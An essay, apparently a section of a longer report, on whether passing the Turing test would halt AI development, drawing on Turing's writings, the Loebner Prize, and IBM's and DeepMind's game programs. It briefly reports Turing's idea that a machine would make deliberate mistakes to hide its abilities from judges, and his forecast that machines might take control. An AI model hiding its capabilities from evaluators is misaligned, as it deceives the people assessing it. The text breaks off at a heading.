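# Would passing the Turing test make AI developers stop improving their systems?

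## What the Turing test is and what "stopping" could mean

The Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and many early researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took it as the standard for their field. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, have now passed it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first pass in the three-party form that Turing described.

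People who discuss the Turing test often assume that passing it would be a real milestone, and some have supposed that it would leave developers with nothing more to do. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist who started out in the late 1970s, described that view to Bawagan (2021) for the magazine *Physics World*. He recalled his generation thinking that if they ever built a machine that could pass, "we certainly would have done our work", and many other people's work too.

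### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If common usage fixes what those words mean, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a related question, based on a parlour game, that an experiment could answer.

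In Turing's original game, a judge questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and must say which is the man. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later researchers adopted, called the three-party test, the judge questions a machine and a person at the same time and picks the person. In the easier two-party test, the judge talks to a single hidden party and says whether it is human. Turing knew this form too. He remarked that examiners already play the game "with the player B omitted" when they hold an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has merely learnt it by heart.

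All the questions and answers pass through a teleprinter or another typed channel, so the judge can't see or hear the players. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw no point in marking a machine down for losing a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. His sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In a radio discussion two years later, he said that the judge could ask anything and that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human.

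Turing offered the game as a criterion for thinking, not a definition, as the philosopher Jack Copeland stresses in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper. Copeland adds that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Turing himself noted that a machine might think in its own way and still give itself away in conversation, just as a man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Failure therefore proves little about whether a machine thinks. Turing claimed only that we need not worry about this objection if a machine succeeds.

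### A criterion at 50% and a forecast at 30%

Turing's criterion compares two error rates. A man and a woman play many rounds, and we count how often the judge decides wrongly. A machine then takes the man's place, and we count again. The machine meets the criterion if the judge is wrong "as often" as before. Copeland notes that the man–woman game supplies the baseline for the score, though commentators have dismissed it as a distraction. Read literally, the criterion sets no fixed percentage. If men fooled the judge in 40 rounds out of 100, a machine that also fooled the judge in 40 would meet it.

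Jones and Bergen use a simpler baseline for indistinguishability, a win rate of 50%. A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge mistakes the machine for the person. The judge is right in the remaining games, so the win rate and the judge's accuracy add up to 100%. A judge who cannot tell the two apart can only guess, and a guesser is right half the time.

The figure most people remember from the 1950 paper comes instead from a forecast. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. A machine would need to fool the judge in only 30% of games to meet that standard, which is far from being indistinguishable from a human. A judge who is right in 70 of 100 games is clearly detecting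 a difference, since guessing would produce a record that good only about four times in 100,000.

The gap between the two marks has caused confusion. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled about 30% of its judges, and Bawagan treats that share as the benchmark for the test. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, denies that the program passed. Her argument is stronger, because 30% was Turing's guess about how far the work would have progressed by a certain date, and he never called it a pass. Two of the language models in Jones and Bergen's more recent trial fall between the two marks. Without instructions to adopt a particular character, they had overall win rates of 36% and 38%. Either rate would have met Turing's forecast, but the judges still correctly identified the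 person in more than six games out of ten.

No trial can prove that a machine's win rate is exactly 50%. It can only fail to show that the rate is lower, which happens easily when the trial is small. Suppose a machine wins 7 games out of 20, or 35%. Judges who were guessing would give it 7 wins or fewer about 13% of the time, so a statistician could not rule out guessing. The same win rate over 200 games would rule it out. Inattentive judges can also make a machine look better than it is, which is why Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that their judges could detect a weak machine. By this stricter standard, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50% in a three-party test whose judges can detect a weak machine.

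### What Turing expected to come afterwards

Turing's predictions of when a machine would pass are hard to reconcile. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he thought that by the end of the century it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. That sounds closer to 50% than to 30%. Eight months later he was far more cautious in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a radio debate with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. When Newman asked about a test with no questions barred, Turing said a machine would need at least 100 years to pass. Proudfoot takes this as his true estimate for a pass. The 1951 talk fits her reading less well, unless he had an easier test in mind.

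Turing was more consistent about what would come after the test, and he never treated equality with people as the point where machines would stop improving. Near the end of the 1950 paper, he hoped that they would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". Earlier, in answering an objection from mathematical logic, he granted that some person might be cleverer than any given machine, but added that other machines might be cleverer still, and so on.

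Turing was blunter in his broadcasts. In May 1951 he said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," and asked where that would leave us. Even if people could control such machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger was remote but not astronomically remote, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He observed that speakers on this subject usually comforted the audience by naming some human trait that no machine could ever imitate, but he declined to do so because he believed that "no such bounds can be set".

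Turing (1951) went furthest in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave on the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He thought machines would probably soon surpass human powers once they had begun to think, and that people should then expect them to take control at some stage.

Turing's proposed method of building the machine also suggests that it could keep improving after it passed. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might program the machine by hand, if "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and then teach it. He did not draw this conclusion himself, but a machine that had learnt enough to pass would have no particular reason to have reached its limit, so its teachers could continue teaching it.

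Turing thought it was futile to give machines human but non-intellectual features, such as the shape of a human body. He hoped that nobody would put great effort into this, and he compared the likely results to artificial flowers. A developer might similarly stop making a system more human-like and keep making it more capable. But Turing was forecasting what machines could become and had no AI companies to observe, so his expectations are weak evidence about what such a company would decide to do.

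### Natural, chosen and imposed stops

Whether passing the test is important is a separate question from whether it would end improvement. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which bears on jobs and fraud. A pass could matter a great deal for those reasons and still give the developer no cause to stop. A pass could also show very little. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 agreed, according to Communications of the ACM, that people are too easily fooled for the test to be worth keeping. Even then, work might end at a pass if a contract or the rules of a prize named it as the endpoint.

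A *natural stop* comes when nothing further can be gained. A program that never loses at noughts and crosses has reached one, because no stronger play exists. The stop in Levesque's recollection would also be natural if a machine that could pass had thereby solved everything else in the field, because its builders would have no work left. Turing's own rules give reason to doubt that passing would mean this. In one of his sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. A machine may therefore have to hide an ability in which it already surpasses people, so the judges won't learn how far that ability goes. Once the judges can only guess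 which contestant is the machine, the test can't measure further improvement, even though the machine may still have much to gain.

A developer makes a *chosen stop* when it could improve its system further but decides not to, out of satisfaction or fear. It can later change its mind. In 1990 the American computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that his work on TeX, his program for typesetting mathematics, was finished, and that from then on he would correct only serious errors. Passing the Turing test could lead an AI company to stop out of satisfaction in the same way only if human-like conversation had been its goal. A developer's fear, and so its motive to stop, would grow as its machine became more impressive. Turing described a similar fear in what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should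 hope and believe that machines cannot think. He judged that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. They were giving a reason to doubt that machines could think and had no policy in mind, but the same dread could lead a developer who believed machines could think to stop improving them.

An *imposed stop* comes from someone other than the developer, such as a legislature, a court, a contract partner or a contest organiser. The important questions are whether the rule sets a measurable threshold, what it requires once a system crosses that threshold, and who can enforce it. Whether the developer is satisfied or what it still stands to gain hardly matters. Companies also write stopping rules for themselves, promising in advance to end some activity at a stated threshold. Such a promise is effectively a chosen stop if the company can rewrite it alone, and is closer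 to an imposed one if an outsider can hold the company to it.

### Retiring, pausing and stopping improvement

"Stopping" can mean retiring a system, pausing work or ending improvement. To *retire* a system is to withdraw it from use, whether or not work on its successors continues. Companies that replace their products every year do this routinely, as when one switches off last year's chatbot and moves its customers to this year's. To *pause* is to halt training or release temporarily, intending to resume, as when a laboratory suspends a training run for two weeks while engineers repair a security fault. To *stop improving* is to end work on greater capability altogether, as when a company keeps selling its present model and never trains a stronger one. A developer can stop improving a system without retiring it, as Knuth did with TeX, which mathematicians still use every day.

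The claim that a pass would make developers stop improving their systems requires the last of these events, a permanent stop. Retiring a system is evidence against the claim if a stronger one replaces it. A pause is harder to interpret while it lasts, because it differs from a permanent stop only in the developer's intentions, which outsiders cannot see. They can check whether the developer has named a condition for resuming and has kept the staff and computers it would need, but sometimes they can only wait. Even a permanent stop by one company would settle the question only for that company, as long as its rivals were free to go on training.

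## The Loebner Prize, a contest that was to end when a machine passed

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first computer to pass the Turing test. Judges would meet every year and give a smaller prize to the most human-like program until one passed, and then the contest would end. The Computer Museum in Boston, which hosted the first round, announced in its newsletter that a program that passed in open-ended conversation would win at least $100,000, with "the prize abolished". Zimmer (1992), who covered the contest for *Discover* magazine, also wrote that the winner would get the money "and the competition would end".

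### The first contest

The committee that planned the first contest, held on 8 November 1991, knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, so it made the test easier. Shieber (1994), who served as a referee, described the arrangements in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. Each contestant chose a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it, talk naturally and avoid "trickery or guile". The organisers found ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and made sure none had special expertise in computer science.

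Six programs took part. Four people were supposed to compete against them, but only two did because of faulty rented computers. The organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines.

Each judge ranked the eight hidden parties from least to most human-like, then drew a line between the machines and the people. On average, the two people came first and second. PC Therapist, by the programmer Joseph Weintraub, came third and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges put it on the human side of the line, but the setup inflated that number. The judges knew that at least two of the parties were people, and exactly two were, so any judge who mistook one of them for a machine had to count a machine as human. Three judges mistook one of the two, Cynthia Clay, for a machine. She talked about Shakespeare, and at least one of those judges reasoned that no human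 could know so much about him.

### Three medals and a threshold that moved

Loebner later divided the reward into three prizes, which Powers (1998) describes in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*. The best program each year earned a bronze medal and $2,000. The first program to pass Turing's text-only test would earn silver and $25,000. To earn gold and the $100,000, a program now had to handle sights and sounds as well. Powers attributes this condition to critics who found the text test too shallow. Loebner (2001) told the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in an e-mail that he believed Turing had meant the test to be more general, and that he had imposed the condition after the prize committee resigned en masse.

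Once the new medals were introduced, a program that passed in open conversation would no longer have ended the contest, as it would have under the 1991 plan. Its author would have won the silver medal, and the contest would have continued. It was also unclear exactly what would end the contest. Powers called the audio-visual condition "as yet undefined" and suggested a version of the kindergarten game of show and tell, in which each participant would receive an object and discuss it. Loebner seems to have left the ending out of his later documents. It is missing from the Loebner Prize home page and from the detailed rules for the 2006 contest, posted in *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (Loebner, 2005).

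Those rules did define the silver medal. Four judges would each spend 27 minutes with a program and a person, then divide 100 points between them according to how human each seemed, with no ties allowed. A program would win silver if at least two of its four judges gave it more points than the person. This standard was generous, since a program that beat a person in only three out of ten comparisons would still meet it about 35% of the time if the judges decided independently. No program ever won the silver medal.

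The format kept changing in other ways. From 1995 the judges could raise any subject. Conversations lasted five minutes in 2003, more than twenty from 2004 to 2007, five again in 2008 and 2009, and 25 from 2010. The annual award also grew. In 2011 the winner received $4,000 with the bronze medal, according to the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* page.

### What the entrants built

Weintraub had started from ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published in 1966. ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who repeated his patients' statements back to them as questions. The program needs no knowledge of the subject being discussed. It looks for trigger words in what the user types, swaps the pronouns and returns the user's words inside a stock phrase. In an exchange that Zimmer reprints, the user remarks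 that ELIZA isn't very aggressive, and ELIZA asks what makes the user think so. When the user says that their father is afraid of everybody, it asks what else comes to mind about the father.

Weintraub found ELIZA repetitive, so he gave PC Therapist many more replies and had it reuse what people had typed earlier. At the contest, a judge complained about the weather and asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The program remarked on the weather, then turned one of the judge's own sentences into a question. When the same judge protested that it was being difficult, the program swapped the pronouns incorrectly and ended its reply with "aren't i?"

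The program succeeded because of its topic. Weintraub had entered it under "whimsical conversation", which is a style of talking rather than a subject, so replies that made no sense were what he had advertised. After the contest, Shieber asked him how he would have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question several times. Both methods broke the rule against trickery. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

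He called the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote to simulate a paranoid patient. The strategy is to give a program a character whose faults match its own. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, because real paranoid patients also dodge questions and change the subject. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who ran the 1991 contest, explained Weintraub's win to Zimmer in much the same way, saying that people tolerate nonsense from wise men, poets and the mentally ill.

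Programs continued to use such methods after the contest opened to all subjects. PC Therapist won the first unrestricted round, in 1995, its fourth victory in five years. *Human-Computer Conversation* recounts that two years later CONVERSE, which expressed strong opinions about Bill Clinton, narrowly beat a program that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. In London in 2001, a judge asked one program whether it knew what a non sequitur was, and it replied that it did but wouldn't tell because that was a trade secret. In *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, De Aenlle (2001) interpreted such coyness as a way to cover gaps in the programming.

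Until 2017, judges saw replies appear one character at a time, so a fast, flawless typist would have looked like a machine. The organisers controlled typing speeds to prevent this, and Shieber lists random typing errors among the "cheap tricks" that the contest rewarded.

The tricks were enough to beat other programs but not to match people. Richard Wallace's ALICE, which matched patterns in the user's words as ELIZA had, won in 2001 with a score of 14, according to University of Miami course notes. No other program scored above 10, and the two people in the contest scored 19 and 24.

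### Shieber's springs and Minsky's hundred dollars

Shieber also argued that the prize had destroyed the point of the test by restricting the topic. Turing chose conversation because a judge can use it to probe almost any human ability, which isn't possible if the judge must stay on one subject and avoid awkward questions. The restriction was also impossible to apply. The referees had debated whether a question about marmosets in the Washington zoo would count as a question about Washington. Shieber thought the committee should have limited the task instead of the topic. Withdrawing money from a bank account is a task that a program can perform well or badly, whereas chatting about finance is still open conversation.

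Shieber's second argument was that a prize is a useful incentive only when the goal lies just beyond existing technology. His model was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, when engineers already understood the basic science. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber then imagined a flight prize founded in 1492 and awarded every year. A man with big springs on his shoes wins the first round. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in twelve months, so the next year's contestants build bigger springs, and after 25 years the organiser announces that there has been little progress. Epstein had said almost exactly that about the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber replied that researchers had made a good deal of progress, but of a kind that an annual contest could not detect. He wanted the money to fund an occasional award for promising ideas, chosen by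 a committee.

Loebner answered Shieber in *why a loebner prize*. He thought the yearly award gave entrants the time Shieber said they lacked, since they could work towards a distant goal knowing that there would always be another contest. He also thought poor early winners would encourage better programmers to enter. Even springs might have been worth studying, he added, because Mozart complained that the mail coach to Vienna in 1781 was hard on his backside. Loebner hoped AI would eventually bring "total unemployment", with machines doing all the work, so he evidently didn't expect progress to end when a machine passed the test, even though his contest would.

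The contest's record supports Shieber. Only three programs entered the second round, and Weintraub won it with the same strategy. Programs in ELIZA's tradition were still winning a decade later, and the language models that eventually passed came from research that the prize did not influence. In a letter to Salon (2003), Loebner made a more modest claim for the Turing test, calling it "one measure of intelligence".

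Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wanted the contest to end. In 1995 he announced his own prize, which Techdirt's *Artificial Stupidity* (2003) describes as $100 for anyone who persuaded Loebner to stop. Loebner joked that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. A program that won the gold medal would end the contest, so its author could also claim Minsky's $100. Nobody collected it. According to Salon, Loebner estimated by 2003 that he had spent more than $200,000 on the project.

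### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The most famous claim of a pass from this period came from a different Turing test contest, which Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading held at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Ten of the 30 judges, or 33%, took the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a human, and Warwick declared that it had passed. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen had begun work on the program in Saint Petersburg in 2001, and it had come second in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008.

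Goostman's character used the same trick as PARRY's. A judge who believes he is talking to a 13-year-old from Ukraine will forgive bad grammar and patchy knowledge. Critics objected to this, and Proudfoot objected to Warwick's pass mark, which was Turing's forecast of 30%. The result was only one judge above that mark. The same program had fooled 29% of the judges in a similar contest in 2012, so the supposed historic first was only a few percentage points better. The judges don't appear to have been merely guessing, since 30 judges who guessed would make ten or fewer mistakes only about 5% of the time.

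Veselov said in the university's press release that his team planned to make Eugene smarter and keep improving its "conversation logic". Other researchers were already looking for a better test. Levesque had proposed one made up of questions that a program cannot dodge with a joke, each asking what a pronoun refers to. In July 2014 the speech-recognition company Nuance announced a $25,000 prize for solving Levesque's test. Loebner's own contest went ahead that November at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked during the war.

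### How the contest ended

Loebner died in December 2016. The AISB, a British society for AI research that had organised the contest since 2014, held three more rounds. In the last, in Swansea in September 2019, members of the public chatted with seventeen programs. They knew they were talking to machines, and there were no hidden people to compare the programs with, so the contest was no longer a Turing test. Steve Worswick's program Mitsuku won for the fifth time. By 2020 the prize was defunct, apparently because no sponsor had replaced Loebner, and no program had won the silver or gold medal.

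Nobody won the gold medal, so the stopping rule never took effect. If someone had won, the rule would have required only the organiser to stop, and the winner could have spent the $100,000 on a better program. Weintraub planned to enlarge PC Therapist's database after his first victory, and Worswick kept competing after his, though these were annual awards and neither man had passed the test. MacCready's team met the Kremer prize's target and still built another aircraft, the *Gossamer Albatross*, which crossed the English Channel under human power in 1979 and won a second Kremer prize. Some of Loebner's hobbyists might well have given up once there was no contest to enter, but a company that earned its money elsewhere would not have had that reason to stop.

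## What IBM and DeepMind did after beating the chess and Go champions

Nobody won Loebner's gold medal, so evidence of what developers do after winning has to come from other contests, such as chess and Go. In each game, a large company set out to beat the best human player, succeeded in public, and then had to decide what to do with its program. IBM faced that decision in 1997, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faced it in 2017.

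### Deep Blue

IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell from Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 to build a computer that could beat the world chess champion. Their machine, Deep Blue, lost its first match against Garry Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. For the rematch, the team improved the formula that scored positions, extended the endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project. The new version could examine 200 million positions a second. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5, the first time a computer had won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls.

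The result was close, with two wins for Deep Blue, one for Kasparov and three draws. Two to one is the most likely split when equal players have three decisive games. According to the History channel's *Kasparov defeats chess playing computer*, Kasparov suggested that people had helped the machine during play, which IBM denied, and demanded another match. IBM refused. In *Blue funk*, a chess column in *The Spectator*, Keene (1997) quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on," and reported that IBM had given the computer new work analysing financial and medical data. The machine never played in competition again and ended up at the Smithsonian museum in Washington.

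Everest was a poor comparison because no mountain is higher, whereas chess programs were about to become far stronger than Deep Blue. Keene had predicted that IBM would withdraw, and his column's headline, a British phrase for a state of terror, hints that the motive was fear. A second victory would have added little to the first, and a defeat would have spoilt it.

### Chess programs after IBM left

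Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated D points above an opponent should take 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the game points, which is about 76% when D is 200.

One match does not show which side has the higher rating. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a group that researches the pace of AI progress, therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win. That year the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's 2851, the highest rating any person had held. Under the rating formula, Rybka would be expected to score about 57 points in 100 games against Kasparov at his best.

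By July 2020 the top program on the Swedish rating list had reached 3558. The human record was then 2882, set by Magnus Carlsen in May 2014. A player rated 676 points below an opponent should score about two points in 100 games. The comparison is rough because programs now earn their ratings mainly by playing one another. Even so, programmers had added about 650 points in the 14 years after Rybka, nearly as much as the gap between the start of professional level, at about 2200, and Carlsen's peak.

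AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance. Perfect play must be a limit in principle, and programmers have reached it in English draughts, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes. The program Chinook took the world title in 1994, after six draws with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group had built Chinook, kept working on the game. In 2007 his team found a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the starting position, though a program that uses it might still learn to beat weak players more often. The team had therefore come close to a natural stopping point, but 13 years after Chinook had drawn level with the best human player.

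### AlphaGo and its successors

Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that experts had written down. Nobody managed to do the same for Go, so DeepMind's AlphaGo learnt from records of human games and then from games against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) called this result a major milestone for AI.

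DeepMind kept improving AlphaGo after it beat the Go champion. In January 2017, a stronger version called Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May, at an event in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo won all three games against the world number one, Ke Jie, and 9to5Google reported that it also beat a team of five players. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, called the event "the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program". They said the research team would turn to general algorithms that might one day help to cure diseases, save energy or invent materials. They also promised one more paper and hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton" and build their own strong Go programs.

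Five months later, in October 2017, the same team published a better player, AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe training it without any human games, starting with only the rules and a neural network with random settings. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program uses those outputs to guide 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would alone. When the game ends, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The adjusted network then guides a stronger search in the next round, so the network always has slightly better play to learn from.

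After three days and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. On DeepMind's Elo scale, the version that played Lee was rated 3739, Master 4858 and the larger AlphaGo Zero 5185.

Two months later the team extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the new program, AlphaZero, which the team trained separately for each game with almost identical settings. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the practice games. In 100-game matches the fully trained program beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, beat the shogi champion Elmo with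 90 wins and 8 losses, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. Scientific American reported that in a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage lay in choosing which ones to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

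Other developers continued the work. Volunteers led by the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, for example, used DeepMind's published method to build a free Go program, Leela Zero.

### Why IBM could leave chess

IBM and DeepMind both retired the program that had beaten the champion. IBM then left chess, while DeepMind gave up matches against people but went on publishing work on stronger programs. These departures made little difference to progress in either game. Chess programs improved steadily for two decades after Deep Blue, as Silver and colleagues note.

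IBM's exit from chess is the best support that games offer for the idea that developers stop at a milestone, since the company gave up a skill it could have improved. It could stop because the match was a demonstration. IBM had also used a game for publicity in 1956, when its president, Thomas Watson, arranged for shareholders to see a draughts program by the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel and predicted that the share price would rise by fifteen points. According to Schaeffer, whose book AI Impacts quotes, it did. Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* describes the chess match, too, as more a huge advertisement for IBM than scientific proof of anything. IBM had its publicity by the evening of the last game. A stronger chess player would have cost more money and had few buyers, since the existing one could already beat practically any customer.

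IBM could sell computing power. It says it applied Deep Blue's architecture to financial modelling and its techniques to data mining and drug research, then went on to build the Blue Gene and Watson computers. This is company publicity, and it is hard to check how much a chess computer contributed to drug discovery. But IBM plainly redirected its effort rather than ending it. It had not given up on public contests either, since Watson beat the champion Ken Jennings at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

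DeepMind had more reason than IBM to keep its method, because the method could learn other things. In Wuzhen, Okun heard Hassabis quote Kasparov: "Deep Blue was the end. AlphaGo is the beginning" (*New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, 2017). A company whose chatbot passed the Turing test would be in IBM's position only if the pass was a showpiece and a better model would earn little more money.

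### How long AI took to cross the human range

Beating a champion means matching the best person alive, whereas the Turing test compares a machine with ordinary people. A developer who wanted to stop at "human level" might therefore have to pick a point within a span of decades. Katja Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that programs took over 30 years to get from a human beginner's level to the top. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) counted about two decades before DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at the video game. He adds that the comparison with people depends on how fast the program is allowed to issue commands.

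The quickest crossing of the human range is in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), where programs took three years to go from beginner to expert level on a test of labelling photographs. Those levels are based on very few people, however. Five volunteers set the beginner level, with a median accuracy of 81%, and the better of two trained annotators set the expert level, with an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody makes a career of this test as people do of chess, so a more gifted labeller might have outperformed programs for longer.

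| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | continuing in 2020 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | 13 years, until the solution of 2007 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | continuing in 2020 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 | continuing in 2020 |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | continuing in 2020 |

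AI can take a long time to cross even a small part of the human performance range. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson looked at programs that detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina. Johnson estimates that they took about ten years to go from just below specialists' level to slightly above it, although the first and last systems compared date from 1996 and 2016.

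### Is the human range narrow?

Some people expect a general AI to pass through the human range of intelligence almost at once. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who places the "village idiot" and Einstein close together on the scale of possible minds. Human brains are nearly identical in design compared with the brains of other animals. They reason that if tiny differences separate a dull person from a brilliant one, engineers should need little extra work to take an AI from one level to the other. A developer whose system matched an average person would then have hardly any time to stop there.

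Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, thinks this reasoning is wrong because the cleverest people may be better copies of the same design. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. A slow one with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's repair because somebody has already designed the car. An inventor whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour still has to do that design work, and may be two centuries away from building one of the fast cars.

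Biology could produce the same pattern in people. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so at any time some people carry more of them than others. This would create a spread in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain, so the spread is weak evidence about that difficulty. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago and did not quickly reach the level of living people.

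A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is what matters. Grace replied that this was her point, since brains can have similar structures and still differ in important ways. The same reader asked whether computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. Grace thought it would be strange if researchers had a good design and only broken versions of it.

AlphaZero makes that reply look weaker than it did in 2015. Its design was good, but before training it played random moves, and four hours of practice took it above Stockfish's level. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, doesn't count those hours as evidence that the range of human ability is narrow, because the first programs to reach a poor human standard at chess and Go had appeared decades earlier. But it allows that the leap may be more relevant to forecasts about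 powerful future systems. Researchers needed decades to find the method, but once a company has one, its system may pass through the whole human range in a single training run, before anyone has considered stopping halfway.

Grace's argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the range of human ability quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing must be slow. She conceded this three days later in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, writing that a more nuanced version of the argument from brains might work. AI Impacts offers some direct evidence that the human range is wide. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of the entrants scored zero while somebody scored 100. AI Impacts also admits that most of its cases of slow progress are board games, and that other skills may behave differently.

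### Where the comparison with conversation fails

Developers can still measure a chess program's progress after it surpasses every human player, because they can test it against other programs that might beat it. The Turing test can't measure progress beyond the point where its judges can only guess. Judges can mistake the machine for the human more than 50% of the time, but only if they have a mistaken idea of how people talk.

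DeepMind's researchers found that a program can be better at imitating human Go experts and still be a weaker player. Alongside the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers warn that human examples may limit what a system can learn. A program that perfectly imitated a Go master would lose to AlphaGo Zero, as the master would, and could improve only by imitating the master less closely.

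Imitating people therefore has an upper limit at human level, unlike playing Go or chess. But the language models that passed the Turing test also write software and solve mathematical problems, and in those tasks, as in chess, a system can keep improving after it surpasses people.

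## The trials in which language models passed, 2023 to 2026

Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, so they have an advantage in imitating people over the Loebner Prize entrants, which used hand-written rules. Once the public could chat with language models, researchers began to test whether judges could tell them from people.

### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

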